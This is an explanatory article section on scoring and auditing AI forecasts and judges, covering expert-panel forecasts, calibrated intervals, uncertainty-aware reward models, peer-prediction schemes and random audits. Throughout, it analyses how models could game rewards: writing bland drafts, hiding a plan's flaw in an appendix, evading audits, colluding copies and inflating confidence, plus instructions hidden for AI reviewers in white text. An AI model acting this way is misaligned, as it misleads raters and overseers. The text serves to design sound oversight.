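Asking a model to forecast the experts' ratings would also change what counts as a mistake. GPT-5 Pro's ratings were closer to the middle of the scale than the experts' were, which Klotzbücher and colleagues list as a failure. But a good forecast should vary less than the ratings it predicts. If a model's ratings have a correlation of 0.4 with the panel's, the best linear forecast based on them has 40% of the panel's standard deviation. Rating too high or too low on average is also easy to correct in a forecast. On the 33 papers, GPT-5 Pro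 rated about 5 points higher than the experts and Claude Opus 4.6 about 8 points lower, and an organiser could adjust later forecasts by these amounts.

Large errors on individual papers are more serious. The experts gave one paper on forest regeneration a rating of 50, while GPT-5 Pro gave it 87. The experts objected that the paper trained its prediction model on data from the period the model was supposed to predict, and GPT-5 Pro's critique doesn't seem to have included this. If GPT-5 Pro had forecast the experts' rating with an interval of 82 to 92, its interval score would have been 10 + 20 × 32 = 650.

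Panel forecasts also suit some questions better than others. When experts rated how openly a paper shared its data and methods, the correlation between their ratings was −0.03 across all 45 papers. If experts agree that little, the panel's mean is mostly noise, and even a perfect judge of openness should give a very wide interval. But agreement on a single criterion is hard to estimate from so few papers. For the strength of a paper's claims and evidence, the experts' rank correlation was 0.40 in the full sample, while a different measure of agreement gave 0.07 on the 33 papers.

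### Intervals around an AI judge's scores

If people have already rated enough similar texts, an organiser can learn how far an AI judge's scores usually are from human ratings. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* used conformal prediction to do this. Three AI judges rated summaries on a scale of 1 to 5, and the researchers used the judges' probabilities for each score to build 90% intervals for the average rating of three people. They used half of the 1,600 summaries for calibration and half for testing. The table shows the results for GPT-4o mini with the method that best balanced interval width and coverage.

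| What the judge rated | Average width | Coverage | Average error of the judge's score | Average error of the interval's midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 0.69 | 90.9% | 1.07 | 0.43 |
| Fluency | 0.92 | 89.4% | 1.98 | 0.49 |
| Relevance | 1.97 | 89.7% | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| Coherence | 2.62 | 89.6% | 1.06 | 0.72 |

Coverage was close to 90% for all four, but the interval for coherence covered almost two thirds of the scale. A user would learn from this width that the judge's coherence score is a weak predictor of human ratings.

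For fluency, the judge's own scores were off by almost 2 points, yet the interval was less than 1 point wide. The method had learned from the calibration data where people's fluency ratings usually lie, and it corrected the judge's scores to match. The corrected midpoints still had a rank correlation of only 0.33 with the human ratings, so the interval is probably narrow because people gave most summaries similar ratings, not because the judge could tell which ones were fluent. A forecaster that ignored the text and always gave the usual range might do nearly as well.

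Coverage was lower on four reasoning datasets with only about 200 examples each. The same method covered 84% to 86% of the human ratings, and another method covered 69% to 79%. Larger calibration sets brought coverage closer to 90%.

Moving the ends of the intervals to possible ratings also helped. The average of three whole-number ratings can be 4.33 or 4.67 but nothing in between. Lowering the top of an interval from 4.5 to 4.33 can't exclude any rating, while raising it from 4.6 to 4.67 may include one more. For one judge and method, moving the ends raised coverage from 86% to 96%.

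*Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* also warns that the intervals inherit the raters' biases. If teachers mark down essays written in a certain dialect, an AI judge calibrated on their marks will predict low marks for such essays, and its intervals will still contain the teachers' marks at the intended rate. Correcting an AI judge's average score with human-checked samples would pass on the same bias.

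### Reward models that report their uncertainty

Developers also use predicted human ratings to train models. A reward model learns from people's ratings or preferences, then scores the responses of the model being trained, so nobody has to read each one. A standard reward model gives each response a single number, which doesn't show whether the response is similar to anything in the reward model's own training data.

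Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, trained a reward model to output quantiles of the rating instead. They used the quantile loss, then adjusted the intervals with ratings they had set aside. The median serves as the reward and the width of the interval as a measure of noise. The model in training then learns less from responses with wide intervals, because the method multiplies each response's effect by

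weight = signal variance / (signal variance + that response's noise variance)

The signal variance is the variance of the rewards in a group of responses minus their average noise variance.

Pan and colleagues illustrate the problem with four responses to a request for a brief, practical tip. A good, short response gets a reward of 8, but the reward model mistakenly gives 20 to a padded response full of bold type and buzzwords. The group's average is 9, so after standardisation the good response scores −0.15 and the padded one +1.66. Training would therefore discourage the good response and strongly encourage the padded one.

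The weights fix only part of this. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 12 for the padded response and 2 for each of the others. The padded response's value then drops from +1.66 to about +0.16. But the good response's value also falls, from −0.15 to about −0.25, because the formula still compares it with an average that includes the spurious 20. Using the same weights to calculate the average would help by bringing it much closer to the three reliable rewards.

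The experiments support the intervals more than the training method. On three datasets of rated responses, Pan and colleagues selected the half that each reward model was most certain about. On the HelpSteer dataset, their model had a mean squared error of 0.387 on this half, compared with 0.396 for the best rival and 0.611 for a standard model on a random half. They write in the abstract that the method reduces reward hacking, in which a model earns high rewards without doing what people want. But their reported experiments test only predictions of existing ratings, and they leave a broader evaluation of live training to future work.

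Wide intervals also can't detect every kind of reward hacking, because they only flag responses whose ratings are hard to predict. If people reliably overrate padded answers, a good reward model will predict the high ratings with a narrow interval, and the padded answers will get nearly full weight.

### Writing for the raters

As with the research plans discussed earlier, a model that predicts the rating of its own work can gain by writing something predictable. Suppose the reward is the expected grade minus half the interval score. For normally distributed grades and an honest 90% interval, the expected reward is the expected grade minus about 2.06 standard deviations.

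| Draft | Expected grade | Standard deviation | Expected interval score | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious | 70 | 10 | 41 | 49 |
| Bland | 60 | 3 | 12 | 54 |

The model chooses the bland draft, although readers would rate it ten points lower on average. The reward is in effect the grade that a draft has a 98% chance of beating, so it favours a writer who avoids any risk of a low grade. It would penalise original work most, because reviewers are likely to disagree about such work and an honest interval has to be wide enough to reflect that.

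The other way to exploit human ratings is to persuade the raters. Suppose a research plan has a serious flaw. Raters will give the plan 50 if they notice the flaw and 75 if they don't. When the plan describes the flaw openly, they have a 60% chance of noticing it. The model can reduce that chance to 2% by moving the description to a long appendix.

| Where the flaw appears | Expected grade | Expected interval score | Expected reward |
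|---|---|---|---|
| In the main text | 60 | 25 | 47.5 |
| In the appendix | 74.5 | 10 | 69.5 |

Hiding the flaw raises the expected grade and makes the grade easier to predict, so the interval score increases the benefit of hiding it from 14.5 points to 22. The model's forecast can still be honest, because the model does expect the raters to miss the flaw.

AI raters have weaknesses too. Klotzbücher and colleagues warn that authors could hide instructions to an AI reviewer in a paper's footnotes or in white text on a white background. They also expect that authors may start writing papers to score well with a model if editors rely on its ratings.

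### Keeping the writer and the forecaster apart

The remedy described earlier for research plans also works for bland writing. The developer rewards the draft only for its grade and the interval only for its score. Training the forecaster on drafts by other people and models is even safer, because its own writing then can't affect its score. The forecaster also shouldn't choose which drafts to forecast, or it would pick the bland ones.

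The forecaster must not influence the raters either. A rater who sees that an AI has forecast a rating of 70 may give something closer to 70, and the forecast would then score better partly because it influenced the rating. The organiser should hide the forecasts until the raters have submitted their ratings.

Separate rewards don't discourage persuasion, because the writer is still rewarded for a high grade. To discourage it, the organiser needs raters who are harder to fool, which could mean giving them more time or a list of possible flaws from another AI model. If this help raised the chance of noticing the flaw to 90% wherever it appeared, the plan's expected grade would be 52.5 in either version. The writer would then gain nothing by moving the flaw to the appendix and would have to fix it to get a better grade. But the writer might learn to fool the model that lists the flaws, so the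 organiser would have to keep testing that model with planted flaws.

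## Scoring a model against other forecasters

Expert panels are expensive, and on some questions, such as what unemployment would have been without a tax rise, even a panel can only guess. An organiser can still ask several forecasters the same question and score each one by how its answer compares with the others. Lehmann advises against this whenever the truth is available, because it turns forecasting into a game: a forecaster's best report no longer depends only on what it believes about the world, as it would under a proper scoring rule, but also on what it expects the others to say. The most an organiser can usually hope for is that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that no forecaster gains by being dishonest while the others are honest.

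### Simple agreement

The simplest scheme, output agreement, rewards two people if they give the same answer. In 2004, von Ahn and Dabbish built a computer game in which two players saw the same image and scored when their labels matched. They paired players at random and banned some words to make collusion harder. The game produced cheap labels for training AI systems, but Lehmann points out that it discourages players from using knowledge that others lack. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better by typing "lynx" than "Iberian lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species. Honesty is an equilibrium only if people expect their belief to be the common one.

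For numerical questions, the organiser could use a peer's estimate in place of the truth in the interval score. Suppose two models rate the same paper, and each has an honest 90% interval of ±10 points around its estimate. Because they have similar training, each is also 90% sure that the other's estimate will be within 3 points of its own. With normal distributions, the expected scores are:

| Interval reported | Chance of containing the truth | Expected score against the truth | Expected score against the peer's estimate |
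|---|---|---|---|
| ±3 | 38% | 55 | 7.5 |
| ±10 | 90% | 25 | 20 |

The best interval for the peer's estimate is ±3, no matter how unsure both models are about the paper. The interval score is still proper, but it elicits an honest forecast of the peer's estimate rather than of the correct answer.

### Proxy scoring against the group average

Averages are usually more accurate than individual estimates, so an average may be a better stand-in for the truth. In 2017, Witkowski and other researchers proposed proxy scoring, which gives each forecaster a proper score calculated as if the average of the reports were the true answer. A forecaster maximizes its expected score by reporting honestly if it expects the average to match its own belief about the truth. Lehmann notes that this condition doesn't always hold, so the scheme isn't fully incentive-compatible even in theory.

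For intervals, the result depends on how much error the forecasters share. The table compares two groups of models whose errors have the same total standard deviation, 6.1 points. In the first group, each model's error is independent of the others'. In the second, most of the error is common to all the models. This shared error has a standard deviation of 5.9 points, and each model adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 1.3 points.

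| Target for the interval score | Best 90% interval, independent errors | Best 90% interval, mostly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| One peer's estimate | ±14 | ±3 |
| Average of ten peers | ±10.5 | ±2.2 |
| Average of very many peers | ±10 | ±2.1 |
| The truth | ±10 | ±10 |

These figures assume normally distributed errors and a model with no information beyond its own estimate. If the errors are independent, the best interval is almost exactly the honest one when the group is large. If the forecasters share an error, enlarging the group moves the best interval slightly further from the honest one, because averaging removes the independent errors but leaves the shared error.

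Lehmann describes two tests on people. In one, people forecast unlikely events more accurately with proxy scoring than with no incentive, and about as accurately as when they were scored on outcomes. In the other, people predicted the box-office revenue of Australian films and earned more for being close to the median report. They did better than random guessing but much worse than they did on other questions, which were scored against the truth and may have been easier.

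### Reciprocal scoring between groups

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, divide skilled forecasters into two groups and ask each person to predict the median of the other group's forecasts. The prize shrinks with the squared distance from that median. The organiser can do the same for each end of an interval:

penalty = (own lower end − other group's median lower end)² + (own upper end − other group's median upper end)²

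This avoids the problem with scoring intervals against a peer's estimate. If the other group honestly reports intervals of about ±10, the best report is also ±10. But if everyone expects everyone else to report ±3, then ±3 is the best report even for those who are more uncertain.

Karger and colleagues illustrate this weakness with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They win a prize only if all three agree. They could all say 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and each of these is an equilibrium. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious modelling, and expect it to lead everyone to the same number, only the last equilibrium remains. The scheme therefore depends on having some forecasters whom the others trust to be diligent and honest.

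It can also discourage people from using private information. A forecaster who has read an obscure foreign article has an incentive to ignore it if the other team won't have seen it. To reduce this problem, Karger and colleagues suggest large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. To prevent collusion, they suggest keeping team membership anonymous and using more than two teams.

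The researchers tested the incentive in June 2021 on ten questions whose answers would be known by the end of the month, on topics such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. After exclusions, 1,284 participants recruited online each gave five quantiles per question. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. They told one group that prizes would go to those closest to the outcomes, another that prizes would go to those closest to the forecasts of a panel of 17 "superforecasters" (people with excellent records in earlier tournaments), and the third that winners would be drawn by lot. The table shows the median error in each group on a standardised scale, where lower is better.

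| Basis for prizes | Participants | Error of the median forecast | Error of all five quantiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luck | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Closeness to superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Closeness to outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters themselves | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

On median forecasts, reciprocal scoring did about as well as scoring on outcomes (p = 0.40), and both beat the lottery. On all five quantiles, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than scoring on outcomes (p = 0.03). However, the five-quantile error is a poor measure of interval quality, because it adds up the squared distances between each quantile and the outcome, which favours forecasters who express no uncertainty. In an example from the study, quantiles of 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 degrees have an error of 1,125 if the temperature turns out to be 75, while five quantiles of 80 have an error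 of only 125.

The choice of reference group also limits what the trial shows. Lehmann argues that participants may have treated the superforecasters as close to the truth, which makes the design more like proxy scoring than two equal groups predicting each other. The superforecasters were competing for prizes based on outcomes, an incentive that wouldn't exist on an uncheckable question.

In a second study, Karger and colleagues used the method on questions of that kind. Two teams of a dozen experienced forecasters predicted each other's estimates of American COVID-19 deaths under 13 policies or combinations of policies. The teams largely agreed, but nobody can observe what would have happened under most of those policies, so agreement doesn't show that the estimates were right. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose pairing every long-range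 question with a reciprocal one. Forecasters would then learn within days how well they had predicted the other team, instead of waiting decades for the outcome.

### The Bayesian truth serum

Dražen Prelec published the Bayesian truth serum in 2004. It asks each person two questions: what is your answer, and what share of people will give each answer? If x is the share of people who gave an answer and y is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, then

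payment = log(x / y) for the person's own answer + the sum over all answers of x × log(person's own prediction / x)

The first term rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. The second rewards accurate predictions and is at most zero.

Honest answers can score best because people treat their own opinions as evidence about other people's. A reviewer who likes a paper will usually give a higher estimate of how many reviewers like it than a reviewer who dislikes it will. She therefore expects "good" to be more common than reviewers predict on average, so she expects her honest answer to score best. This argument assumes a large group whose members started with the same beliefs and would draw the same conclusions from the same evidence.

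Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, give an example that shows how the minority can come out ahead. The question is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. (The capital is Harrisburg.) Suppose 80% of people say yes and predict that 95% will agree with them. The other 20% say no, but they know that the mistake is common and predict that 80% will say yes. The formula then gives these payments:

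| Answer | Actual share | Typical predicted share | First term | Second term | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 80% | 92% | −0.14 | −0.14 | −0.28 |
| No | 20% | 7% | 1.11 | 0 | 1.11 |

The related "surprisingly popular" rule uses the same comparison to choose an answer. It picks "no" because more people said no than the group predicted.

Lehmann notes that the truth serum works only for categories, so an organiser would have to divide a rating scale into bands and ask each forecaster to pick one. The predictions form a distribution of what other forecasters will say, not an interval for the truth. If the forecasters all pick the same band, an honest prediction is narrow even when nobody knows much about the paper.

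Groups can also earn as much or more by coordinating on dishonest answers. In a 2014 experiment that Lehmann describes, Gao and colleagues had online workers play repeated rounds of peer prediction, a similar scheme that pays people for how well their reports predict someone else's. The workers quickly learned to coordinate on false reports that paid more than the truth. Workers paid a flat fee were more honest. The game was unusually easy to exploit, and telling the truth took no effort, which favoured the flat fee.

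Most tests of the truth serum haven't tested its formula. Researchers told participants that honesty would maximise their pay without explaining how, which Lehmann calls the "intimidation method". This often works, as in one experiment where people giving real money donated 44% of their earnings, while people answering hypothetically said they would donate 77%. When people were told that honesty would pay, the hypothetical figure fell to 47%. But this shows that people believed the assurance, and they might have believed it even if the researchers had paid everyone the same. After reviewing more than 25 schemes, Lehmann finds the evidence for them "sparse and weak" and doesn't yet recommend using them in science, policy or business. The main obstacle is that most are too complicated to explain to participants.

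### Self-resolving markets and better-informed references

A reference forecaster who knows more is a better substitute for the truth. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, build a market on this idea. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and give a probability for a yes-or-no question. After each forecast, the market closes with a fixed probability. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee. Everyone else receives

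payment = r × log(q / q′) + (1 − r) × log((1 − q) / (1 − q′))

where q is the forecaster's own probability, q′ is the previous forecaster's and r is the final forecaster's. The payment measures how much the forecaster improved on the previous forecast, using the final one in place of the truth. Anyone who repeats the previous forecast earns nothing, so a group that settles on one uninformative answer earns nothing either.

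It helps to see what goes wrong with a poorly informed reference. Suppose a paper has a 50% chance of being good, and each forecaster gets an independent hint that is right 80% of the time. A forecaster with a favourable hint should honestly say 80%. If the reference doesn't see that report, the forecaster's best report is the average probability it expects the reference to give:

| Number of hints the reference has | Best report |
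|---|---|
| 1 | 61% |
| 3 | 70% |
| 5 | 74% |
| 10 | 78% |
| Unlimited | 80% |

With few hints, the reference stays closer to 50% on average, so the forecaster should too. Showing the reference the earlier reports removes this incentive to hedge but creates an incentive to mislead. A reference with no information of its own would copy the last report. If the previous forecast was 50%, the forecaster would then score 0.69 by claiming certainty but only 0.19 by honestly reporting 80%. One misleading report has little effect on a reference that also has plenty of independent evidence.

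This is why the last few forecasters get a flat fee. Everyone paid by the formula is then followed by several forecasters who each add evidence. Because the market closes at a random time, nobody knows in advance whether they will be among the last. If the market has a 5% chance of closing after each forecast and the last five forecasters get the flat fee, each forecaster has a 77% chance of being paid by the formula.

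Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium under assumptions similar to those for ordinary prediction markets. Forecasters must start with the same beliefs and update them rationally, and their evidence must be independent given the true answer. The last assumption rules out shared mistakes. If every forecaster misreads the same graph, the final one sees many forecasts but has no evidence that could correct them.

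A better-informed reference helps with intervals too. Suppose a model's honest interval is ±10, and the reference knows everything the model knows and more. If the organiser scores the model's interval against the reference's estimate, the best interval depends on how much uncertainty the reference has left:

| Reference's honest 90% interval | Model's best interval against the reference's estimate |
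|---|---|
| ±10 | ±0 |
| ±8 | ±6 |
| ±5 | ±8.7 |
| ±0 | ±10 |

The organiser can correct the remaining gap by drawing a random value from the reference's whole forecast and scoring the model's interval against that value. The draw adds back the reference's uncertainty, so the best interval is ±10 in every row. This works only if the reference is calibrated and the model can't influence it. The proof by Srinivasan and colleagues doesn't cover interval scores. For continuous quantities, they suggest dividing the range into parts and running a yes-or-no market for each, but warn that the probabilities of extreme values may be hard to elicit.

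### When AI models make the same mistakes

AI models share errors often enough that it would undermine most of these schemes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a benchmark from October 2026, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. In the same benchmark, a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, but voting couldn't identify which one.

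This problem may get worse as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among accurate models, and among models with the same developer or architecture. Some of the agreement has nothing to do with knowledge. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues gave models random strings of characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D, with no right answer. The choices of some pairs of models still had a correlation of up to 0.35.

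The same researchers pooled 125 answers per question from five open models on four sets of questions, and no method of combining them was consistently better than a single answer. The surprisingly popular rule was also unreliable. On 35 expert-level questions, choosing the opposite of its answer was right 80% of the time, while on the other sets the opposite did no better than chance. Models were much better at predicting how other models would answer than at judging whether an answer was right, so scoring them on agreement would reward them for predicting each other's answers, which they can already do.

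Agreement is more informative when models make different mistakes. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), one model wrote 12 solutions to each problem, and a group of models chose among them. On one of seven sets of problems, the group's choice was right 56.7% of the time, compared with 36.7% for the answer the first model gave most often and 30.0% for the choice of a single model acting as judge. The gains on the other sets were much smaller. The paper attributes the benefit to the models' errors being less correlated, so an organiser should choose reference forecasters from different developers and give them different evidence.

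The protections designed for people work less well when the forecasters are copies of one model. Fifty people may each have an independent chance of finding an obscure article, but fifty copies with the same tools may all find it or all miss it. In that case, fifty copies are no more likely to find it than one. Anonymity doesn't prevent copies from coordinating either, because they can reach the same answer without communicating. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) found that hiding the other participants' answers barely reduced agreement among reasoning models on a well-known logic puzzle. On a disguised version of the puzzle, they still agreed strongly, mostly on wrong answers.

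If every copy of a model rates every paper 50 and gives an interval of zero width, every copy gets a perfect interval score of 0 against its peers. This is the worst answer the copies could share, but a training algorithm would make it more likely whenever it raised the reward.

### Peer prediction in evaluation and training

These schemes are hard to test on people because they are complex, but that is less of a problem for AI models. A capable model can read the formula, and a model in training doesn't have to understand it, because the rewards change its behaviour anyway. Two experiments from 2026 used this approach.

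Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, score an answer by how much it helps a separate "expert" model predict another participant's answer:

score = log(probability of the other answer after seeing this one) − log(probability before)

If an answer raises the expert's probability for another answer from 20% to 60%, it earns log 3, or about 1.1. If the expert was already 95% sure of the other answer and stays 95% sure, the first answer earns nothing. Honesty is an equilibrium if the participants and experts share the same initial beliefs, and approximately an equilibrium if there are many of them with varied beliefs. The expert can be weak because it only has to notice connections between answers, not know which is right.

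The researchers used four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, and instructed one to deceive. The expert had 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth as many as each Llama copy. They collected 37,079 questions from 85 subjects and scored the models' answers without using the correct ones. After training a model on 50,000 deceptive answers, they trained it again to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones. This restored most of its lost accuracy and worked better than asking a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers directly. In separate tests, direct judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap was a hundredfold.

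In that training setup, though, three of the four participants were honest. Qiu and colleagues say their theorems cover a participant who deceives alone, and they leave collusion to further research. A shared misconception poses a similar problem, because if two models have learned the same falsehood, one model's answer helps predict the other's just as it would if both had learned the truth.

Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, used the Bayesian truth serum as a reward to train a model not to change its answers to please the user. SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, received true-or-false questions along with a user's opinion. For each question it generated 64 responses, each with an answer and a prediction of how many people would answer "true". The reward calculation treated these responses as the group of respondents and never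 used the correct answer. On 100 test questions, the share of answers that changed when the user gave an opinion fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy with the opinion included rose from 80% to 93%.

The next table shows what happened when they changed the reward.

| Reward | Change in answers that flipped | Change in accuracy under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Full truth serum | −19 points | +13 points |
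| First term only (surprisingly common answers) | +24 points | −29 points |
| Second term only (accurate predictions) | −14 points | +11 points |
| Correct answers | −18 points | +17 points |

The full truth serum did nearly as well as training on correct answers. Without the reward for accurate predictions, the model gave the same answer to nearly everything, and such uninformative agreement is a risk under the theory. Mytsyk and colleagues can't explain why the prediction reward worked almost as well alone, since it doesn't depend on the model's answer. Under their theory, a group could also earn the full reward by always stating the opposite of what it believes. They expect training to avoid this because the model starts out mostly honest.

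The benefit was much less clear for four other small models. Their flips on the same test changed by −9 to +3 points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. But all five models held their positions longer in conversations with repeated pressure, and the increase was statistically significant for three of them. Each result comes from a single training run.

Neither experiment asked for intervals, so they don't show that peer prediction can teach a model how uncertain it should be. Mytsyk and colleagues also point out that their reward moves a model towards what it already believes, so it would preserve any error in that belief.

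## Checking a random sample of answers

An independent check of the answer can sometimes reveal a mistake that all the forecasters share, which comparing their forecasts can't do. Some checks are expensive but possible, such as repeating an experiment or paying a specialist to spend a week on a research plan. These checks can change the answer a lot. Tyner and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, repeated studies from 164 papers, and the median effect fell from a correlation of 0.25 to 0.10.

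Nobody can afford this for every answer, but an organiser can audit a few, chosen at random.

### Why a few checks are enough

Suppose an organiser checks each answer with a probability of 5% and charges the interval score (the width plus a penalty for a miss) only when it checks. The model's expected loss is then

0.05 × expected interval score

Checking a random sample of answers multiplies every interval's expected loss by the same constant, so it doesn't change which interval has the lowest. In the paper-rating example, the honest interval of 55 to 75 has an expected loss of 25, and the overconfident interval of 60 to 70 has an expected loss of 38. If 5% of answers are checked, these become 1.25 and 1.9, so the honest interval still has the lower expected loss.

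Rare checks shrink the incentive, from 13 points to 0.65 in this example. This matters if the forecaster cares about anything besides the score, such as saving effort. The organiser can restore the full incentive by dividing each checked score by the probability of a check, which here means multiplying it by 20. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this weighting for AI agents that report their confidence in their contributions to a shared task.

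The forecaster must not be able to tell which answers the organiser will check, or it could be careless about the rest. Zhou and colleagues therefore draw the audits after the agents have reported. A random draw isn't enough if the organiser then skips difficult cases. The replication project sampled 3,900 papers at random, but feasibility, resources and the interests of available researchers determined which replications went ahead. Psychology made up 24% of the sampled papers and 35% of the completed replications. A model trained on these results could learn which kinds of paper rarely get checked. It would be better to draw fewer papers and check every one.

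### Checks that depend on the report

If a model's report affects its chance of being checked, the model can avoid checks by changing its report. This is a risk of using a small budget to check the answers that look most suspicious, though that approach seems sensible.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, studied how the choice of what to check affects honesty when models rate how much each part of a question influenced their answer. A checker can test a rating by changing that part of the question three times and seeing how often the answer changes. The penalty was the squared error, which is proper, but the checker mostly tested the parts that the model had rated as important. Even an honest rating loses points on average when it is checked, because three trials give only a noisy estimate. A simulated agent that maximised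 its expected score therefore rated 37% of the parts at zero to make checks less likely. When the chance of a check didn't depend on the ratings, the agent was always honest. Choosing 10% of the checks this way was enough to make about 98% of its ratings honest.

Five commercial language models made the same switch almost every time when given a table of expected payoffs, but were much less strategic when given only a description of the rules. A model in training might still learn to avoid checks without understanding the rules, because doing so would earn higher rewards.

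For intervals, an organiser might check 20% of those narrower than 30 points and 2% of the others:

| Interval | Expected interval score | Chance of a check | Expected loss without weights | Expected loss with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 to 75 (honest) | 25 | 20% | 5.0 | 25 |
| 50 to 80 | 30.5 | 2% | 0.6 | 30.5 |

If scores are not weighted, the model does better by widening its interval to make a check less likely. Dividing each score by the chance that the interval would be checked gives honest intervals the best expected score again. For example, a score is multiplied by 5 if the chance was 1 in 5, and by 50 if it was 1 in 50. The organiser can therefore check suspicious answers more often, provided that every answer has some chance of being checked and the weights reflect that chance.

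Weights also prevent a biased estimate of coverage. If a tenth of the answers look suspicious and their intervals have 50% coverage, while the rest have 94%, overall coverage is about 90%. Checking only the suspicious answers would give an estimate of 50% and miss every error in the answers that looked fine.

### When the forecaster wants a particular answer

A proper scoring rule may not keep reports honest if the report also brings some other benefit. Zhou and colleagues told language models that the agents reporting the highest confidence would be selected, and that selection had value. The models raised their reported confidence by an average of 22 percentage points. Adding a squared-error penalty reduced this to 7 points, but about half of the eligible agents still crossed the cut-off for selection. Under a proper rule, a small exaggeration barely worsens the expected score, but the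 benefit of being selected is the same however small the exaggeration. Their remedy is to subtract the value of selection from the payment, which works only if the organiser knows that value.

In *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026) consider students who grade their own home exams and want high grades. In one of their schemes, every student gets at least 60 out of 100, and higher claims are more likely to trigger a supervised retest. A student who claims 80 faces a 25% chance of a retest and gets zero if the claim proves false. Cheating then earns 0.75 × 80 = 60 on average, which the student is guaranteed anyway. With real SAT scores, a scheme of this kind inflated grades by less than 5% on average while retesting only 20% of students. Such a scheme requires a perfectly accurate retest, because otherwise an honest student could underperform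 on it and get zero.

### What rare checks cost

Weighting keeps the average reward right but makes individual rewards much noisier. If the score has mean M and variance V when every answer is checked, and the chance of a check is e, the weighted score has a variance of

(V + (1 − e) × M²) / e

For the honest interval of 55 to 75, M is 25 and the standard deviation is about 21 points. Checking only 5% of answers raises the standard deviation to about 144 points, so the variance is 47 times as large. Zhou and colleagues found 15-fold and 30-fold increases in two tasks with 10% of answers checked.

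The organiser can remove some of this noise without checking more answers, because measuring an interval's width doesn't require the true answer. Applying the width penalty to every answer, and weighting only the penalty for misses, reduces the standard deviation from 144 to about 96 without changing the incentives. In training, a developer can avoid weights by scoring all of a model's responses to each checked question and ignoring the other questions, but the model then learns from a twentieth as many questions.

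Checks also have to be numerous enough to measure coverage. With 100 checks, the standard error is about 3 percentage points, so a measured coverage of 87% would be unsurprising from a model with either 90% or 85% coverage. Suppose the organiser accepts a 5% risk of wrongly calling a calibrated model overconfident, and wants an 80% chance of catching one whose coverage is really 85%. The number of checks it needs is

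[(1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.84 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) / 0.05]² ≈ 252

The same calculation for other levels of coverage gives:

| True coverage of the 90% intervals | Checks needed |
|---|---|
| 88% | about 1,470 |
| 85% | about 250 |
| 80% | about 70 |
| 70% | about 20 |

The number of checks needed hardly depends on how many answers the model gives, so 250 are enough for five thousand answers or five million. At The Unjournal's price of about $1,700 per paper, 250 checks would cost about $425,000. Measuring coverage separately for theoretical and experimental papers would double that. Small audits are therefore good for detecting the severe overconfidence found in current models, but not for certifying that a model is well calibrated.

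### Correcting a cheap grader

An organiser can get more from its checks by combining them with an AI judge that grades everything. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, do this for answers that are either right or wrong. The checks supply two numbers: the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of good answers it accepts, and its specificity, the share of bad answers it rejects. Then

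true share of good answers = (share accepted + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70% accepts 600 of 1,000 research plans, the corrected share of sound plans is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 50%. With 500 sound plans and 500 flawed ones, the judge would accept 450 of the sound plans and 150 of the flawed ones, for a total of 600.

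The corrected estimate is still uncertain. If experts measured the two rates on 100 sound and 100 flawed plans, the 95% confidence interval would be roughly 50% plus or minus 10 points. If the experts instead checked 200 random plans and the judge was ignored, it would be plus or minus 7 points. Lee and colleagues show that a judge that is equally accurate on good and bad answers must be right at least 85% of the time before their correction can beat human checks alone. None of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough at predicting which of two chatbot responses people would prefer, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On an easier benchmark, the much weaker GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

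With a random sample, the organiser can use a simpler correction that also works for numerical ratings:

corrected average = judge's average over all answers + average of (check − judge) over the checked answers

In the example, this reduces the margin from 7 points to about 6, or to about 4 if the judge is right 95% of the time. Lee and colleagues warn that this method fails if the checked answers come from a batch of different quality. If 75% of the plans in an earlier batch were sound, the judge's two kinds of error would have cancelled out, so the simple correction would be zero and the organiser would report 60% for the new batch instead of 50%. Lee and colleagues' formula still gives 50%, as long as the judge's two error rates haven't changed.

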